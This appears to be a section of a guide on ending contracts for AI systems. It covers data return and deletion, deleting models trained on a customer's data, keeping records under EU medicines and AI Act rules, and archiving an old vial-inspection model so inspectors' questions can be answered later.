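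The buyer should check the returned data before the supplier deletes anything, because a missing file may be impossible to recover afterwards. A deletion certificate can't prove that no copy remains, but a detailed list of what the supplier deleted is harder to write carelessly than a statement that it deleted everything. The buyer can check for itself that the accounts are closed by trying the old passwords and tokens.

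Deleting the training data doesn't remove what a model learned from it, so regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

Deleting a model is simple if the supplier trained it for one customer. If the vial manufacturer's images went into a model that 20 other plants use, the supplier can't delete it without stopping production lines at those plants. A realistic contract would require the supplier to leave the images out of the next retraining and withdraw the old version by a set date. The manufacturer has to negotiate this before it hands over the images, since reliably removing them afterwards normally requires retraining the model.

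Some records must be kept after the system is retired. EU medicines rules require manufacturers to keep batch records for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification for release, whichever is longer. For a medicine with a three-year shelf life, the vial inspector's last batch records must therefore be kept for at least five years after certification. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market.

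The manufacturer should keep the weights, code, settings, test results and change records together, with the supplier's public key for checking the signatures. It should also keep a computer, or a tested software copy of one, that can run the old model. If an inspector asks four years later why the model passed a particular vial, the manufacturer can answer much better by rerunning the model on that vial's image than by showing a report that the model once passed its tests. The contract therefore has to let the manufacturer keep an archived copy after its licence ends, for inspections and investigations only.

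The bank can't archive the host's model, so it has to keep the messages, answers, documents used and version names instead. These records contain personal data, and the bank should delete them when its legal reason for keeping them ends. Until then it should store them away from its live systems, where no other AI assistant can read them.
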